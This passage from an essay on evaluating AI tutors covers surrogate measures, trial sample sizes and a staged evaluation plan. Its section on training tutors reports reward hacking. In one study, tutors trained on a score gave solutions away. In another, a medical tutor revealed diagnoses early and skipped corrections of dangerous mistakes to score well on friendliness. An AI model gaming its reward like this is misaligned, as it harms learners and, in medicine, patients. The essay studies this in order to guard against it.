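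Platform time is especially hard to compare between tutors, because counting hours treats an hour with each tutor as equal when one may raise scores more. Google and Fab AI estimate that each hour with Gemini raised scores by 0.016 SD, with a plausible range of 0.002 to 0.031. The estimate for an hour with Khan Academy in Tennessee was 0.007 SD.

Counting resolved errors can also understate the difference between tutors. In the British trial, according to Eedi, a human tutor working alone helped 94.9% of students resolve their underlying misconception, and the supervised AI helped 95.4%. On the first question of the next topic, the AI's students were about five points ahead, though that lead may be chance. When nearly every student succeeds with help, the success rate can't show much about which help is better.

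### The cost of measuring learning directly

If surrogates are this unreliable, a developer might prefer to measure year-end learning every time. The arithmetic explains why few do. A trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 times its standard error. With two groups of n students each, the standard error is √(2/n) SD. Setting the effect δ equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

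students per group ≈ 16 ÷ δ²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD takes about 400 students in each group, or 800 in all. With only 400 students in all, an observed effect of 0.2 SD could be statistically significant, but the trial would miss a true effect of that size about half the time. Detecting an effect of 0.06 SD, like Khanmigo's over a year, takes about 4,400 students in each group.

Assigning whole classes raises the required sample, because classmates share a teacher and resemble one another. Researchers multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 students in a class and 15% of the variation between classes, the multiplier is 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6. A pretest that has a correlation of 0.7 with the final test explains about half of the variation in scores and roughly halves the required sample.

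| Effect to detect | Individual students | Individuals with a pretest | Whole classes | Whole classes with a pretest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 SD | 400 | 200 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 0.06 SD | 4,400 | 2,300 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

These are students per group, and they assume that the pretest explains as much of the variation between classes as within them.

The Sierra Leone trial lost precision by assigning whole classes instead of individual students. It enrolled 1,763 students, but they were in only 48 classes, and the plausible range for the gain of 0.258 SD ran from 0.027 to 0.488. Assigning about 290 students individually, without a pretest, would have given a range about as wide.

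Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem in the Taiwanese programming course by assigning individual students, which was possible because students can't easily pass on an adaptive order of problems to each other. Their result of 0.15 SD came from 770 of the 1,047 students who had started. They excluded students who dropped out, those flagged for cheating and some who weren't on the standard programme. Losses were similar in both groups, but the estimate applies to students who finish a five-month course.

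Most experiments are much smaller. Chung and colleagues cite a review of experiments with ChatGPT in which the typical group had 35 to 37 students and about 70% of the studies of learning lasted eight weeks or less. By the formula, a trial with 36 students in each group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.67 SD or larger, which is eleven times Khanmigo's effect.

A surrogate index can also make an estimate more precise, because it removes variation in the later outcome that is unrelated to the early measure. In the job-training check, the standard error fell by 35%, as it would in a trial more than twice as large. Sigerson and colleagues warn that this precision can mislead, because the margin of error doesn't account for the risk that the assumptions are wrong.

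### Training a tutor on the measure

A developer can use a measure of learning to train a tutor as well as to judge it. In reinforcement learning, a model holds many conversations, gets a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The students are usually simulated, since training takes more conversations than a developer could arrange with real students. Any gap between the score and real learning matters more in training than in judging, because training will shift the tutor towards replies that raise the score even if they don't help students learn.

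*The Assistance Dilemma*, from ETH Zurich, tests a tutor by giving a simulated student a new problem after their conversation. The problem needs the same method, and the program hides everything the tutor wrote, so only the student's own messages can help. In an earlier method, the student tried the same problem again with the tutor's messages still in view, so a tutor could get a perfect score by stating the answer.

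This score resembles the unaided tests that work best with real students, but training on it alone was not enough. A tutor trained that way still gave the solution away in 61% of conversations, and its simulated students achieved 23% of the possible improvement. A second tutor was trained with two extra rules, which failed a conversation if the tutor said something false or gave the solution away. It gave the solution away in 31% of conversations, but its students achieved 25% of the possible improvement, so the score hardly distinguished the two tutors.

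The simulated student was a language model that never changed during training, and it did about as well after copying a solution as after working one out, which may not be true of a twelve-year-old. The comparison also covered only one training run of a small model for each version, so the exact percentages could change. But if the finding holds, developers who train tutors on simulated learning will need separate rules for the tutor's behaviour. Banning solutions entirely would deprive beginners of worked examples, which can help them learn.

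Training also removed a useful behaviour. The tutor more than doubled how often it asked students to justify their reasoning, from 9% of its moves to 22%, but it stopped setting independent work altogether. Each conversation covered one problem and ended with the test, so independent practice had no time to improve the result. Similarly, a tutor for real students could stop spreading practice over several days if a developer rewarded it for that afternoon's quiz results, which would come too early to show the benefit.

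*ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes two more shortcuts, both taken by a tutor for medical students. When the researchers rewarded the tutor for getting the group to the right diagnosis, it revealed the diagnosis early. When they rewarded friendliness, it softened or skipped corrections of dangerous mistakes. They then gave unsafe replies a penalty too large for good teaching style to offset. The share of replies that triggered this penalty, or a similar one for badly structured replies, fell from 8% to 12% early in training to under 2% by the end.

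Other developers train tutors on the grades a model gives their teaching. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used eight criteria, including accuracy, withholding the answer and emotional support. The tutor's average grade rose from 69 to 84 out of 100 when a different model graded it on those criteria. Teachers also compared it with other tutors without knowing which was which. The study shows that training can raise a tutor's grades for teaching, but it involved no students, so it doesn't show whether anyone would learn more.

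The Taiwanese system chose each student's next problem using signals from practice, such as how many serious attempts she had needed and how she talked to the chatbot. The researchers then evaluated the system with a written exam, taken without AI and marked by external graders. This exam could have revealed whether the practice signals were misleading. Developers who train on a quiz should likewise keep a separate test, with different questions and a longer delay, that they never use in training.

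### What the laboratories measure

Both OpenAI and Google have begun measuring learning with their own tools. In March 2026, OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) announced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, a set of measures developed with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative. OpenAI planned to try it over several months with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. At the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026), no long-running study had shown how generative AI affects learning.

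OpenAI started the project after a trial of its study mode with more than 300 college students. Students who could use study mode scored roughly 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than students who used ordinary online resources. On a neuroscience exam the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The company concluded that it needed to follow learners for longer than one exam.

The suite includes automatic graders that score moments in a conversation and track how a student's persistence and habits change. It also includes standard tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking, and can add exam scores where schools supply them. OpenAI intends to use the outcomes to improve its models, but the conversation graders produce surrogates, and training on them could repeat the problems in the simulated experiments. The exam scores could show whether that is happening, provided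 that nobody trains on them. OpenAI's later newsletter, *A consequential moment for AI and education*, describes research collaborations that should continue across model releases but gives no results from Estonia.

In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) reports that the share of students' questions aimed at building skills rose from 68% in the first week of the trial to 90% in the last, and takes this as proof that students wanted to understand. The rise may be a good sign, but teachers were setting the tasks, and nobody has shown that this share predicts later scores. The test at the end of the programme is better evidence, although it doesn't show what students remembered a term later.

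### An evaluation in stages

The plan below, inferred from the trials, combines quick measures with slow ones. Each stage has a precedent, but the whole sequence seems to be untested.

| Stage | How often | What the developer does | What should stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted tests | Every version | Runs fixed conversations that check level, answer-giving, accepted mistakes and response to silence | Any fault above its own limit |
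| Short trial | Every major version | Assigns students to the old tutor, the new one or practice without a tutor, then gives an unaided quiz weeks later | Lower quiz scores than with the old tutor or no tutor |
| Year-long trial | Every year or two | Keeps a random group without the tutor and tests everyone at the end of the year and a year later | No gain, or a loss, after a year |
| Revision | After each long trial | Compares the quiz forecasts with the year-end results | Forecasts that had the wrong sign |

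The short trial needs a group without a tutor because students can learn more from one tutor than from another and still learn no more than they would from a textbook, as happened with GPT Tutor in Turkey. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD takes about 1,600 students in each group, or about 800 with a pretest. The platform can assign students to groups individually and automatically.

A trial with a very short quiz, like NUMI's two questions on the practised topic, would need more students. If half of the variation in quiz scores comes from luck, such as lucky guesses or misread questions, a true effect of 0.1 SD looks like 0.07 SD, and the trial needs twice as many students. Ten questions over two occasions, including some problems unlike those in practice, would be better.

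The developer can keep updating the tutor during the year-long trial, as Google did in Sierra Leone. The result then describes the service a school would have received over that year, including its updates. It doesn't show what the final version does, which Sigerson and colleagues list as an open problem. But if the tutor changes three times during the year, and the short trials show each new version doing slightly better than the last on the delayed quiz, the developer has some reason to think the final version is at least as good as the year's average.

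At the revision stage, developers use later outcomes to improve the early measures. Suppose the quizzes forecast a gain of 0.10 SD and the year-end test shows 0.04. The gain may have faded, in which case the developer should discount the next quiz gain. The tutor may instead have taught the quiz topics well but taken time from the rest of the course, in which case the quiz should cover more of the course. The forecast may also have been right and the low result due to chance. If the trial's standard error is 0.03, the result is two standard errors below the forecast, and a miss that large happens about one time in twenty when the forecast is right. A second long trial would do more to distinguish these explanations than further analysis of the first.

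One long trial can test a forecast, but it can't supply the weights for one that combines several early measures into an index. Sigerson and colleagues point out that estimating an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components. A developer with two long trials should therefore rely on one or two early measures, such as the delayed quiz and a transfer test. The experts also agreed that an index usually works only for experiments of the same kind. A quiz that forecasts well for algebra practice at age 13 may not forecast well for essay writing at 17.

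### Cost, fairness and obsolete models

Most developers can't run a trial with 10,000 students in each group. But schools already give year-end tests, which were useful in the ASSISTments study in North Carolina, and a large platform already has the students. If a tutor's design keeps its effects from spilling over to classmates, students can be assigned individually and given a pretest, which cuts the number needed to detect an effect as small as Khanmigo's to about 2,300 per group. Small companies could share a trial that tests several tutors against a single comparison group, paid for by a funder such as Accelerate. A small company could also skip the long trial if its tutor closely resembles one that has already been through such a trial, though it would be assuming that the results carry over.

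Some parents and teachers will object to keeping a tutor from half of the students. The objection would be strong if the tutor were known to work, but several of the trials found no gain, and plain GPT-4 did harm, so students in the comparison group may be missing nothing or may be better off. Schools can give the comparison group the tutor the following year, although this ends the comparison and makes later follow-up harder. Or they can give every student the tutor for some randomly chosen topics. That is fair to everyone, but it can't show whether the tutor changes how much students study overall, because the same students are in both groups.

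The students with the tutor need protection too. The researchers should set a limit in advance on how far the tutor group can fall behind, and stop the trial if delayed quizzes during the year show a larger gap. Linking a child's conversations to her test scores also calls for consent. In Sierra Leone, the researchers obtained it from parents and teachers and asked the students as well. Researchers can't reasonably forbid the comparison group to use ChatGPT at home, so they should ask both groups about it. The result will then show what the tutor adds to whatever students already do.

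The remaining objection is that the model will be obsolete before the results arrive. Google and Fab AI chose to evaluate the Guided Learning feature rather than one generation of Gemini, and argue that fast trials of this kind can complement longer research. The results still apply after an update if the feature behaves in much the same way, which the scripted tests can check. Findings about behaviour may also hold for later models, as the finding about copying in the Turkish trial probably will.

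Sigerson and colleagues list radical changes to a product among the cases in which simple surrogates may fail. Khanmigo's redesign since the Tennessee trial is probably a radical change rather than an update. The two-year result and any forecast based on how students used the old tutor are therefore weak guides to the new one. Khan Academy would need another long trial to find out what the redesign does, and could start with short trials while it waits for the result.
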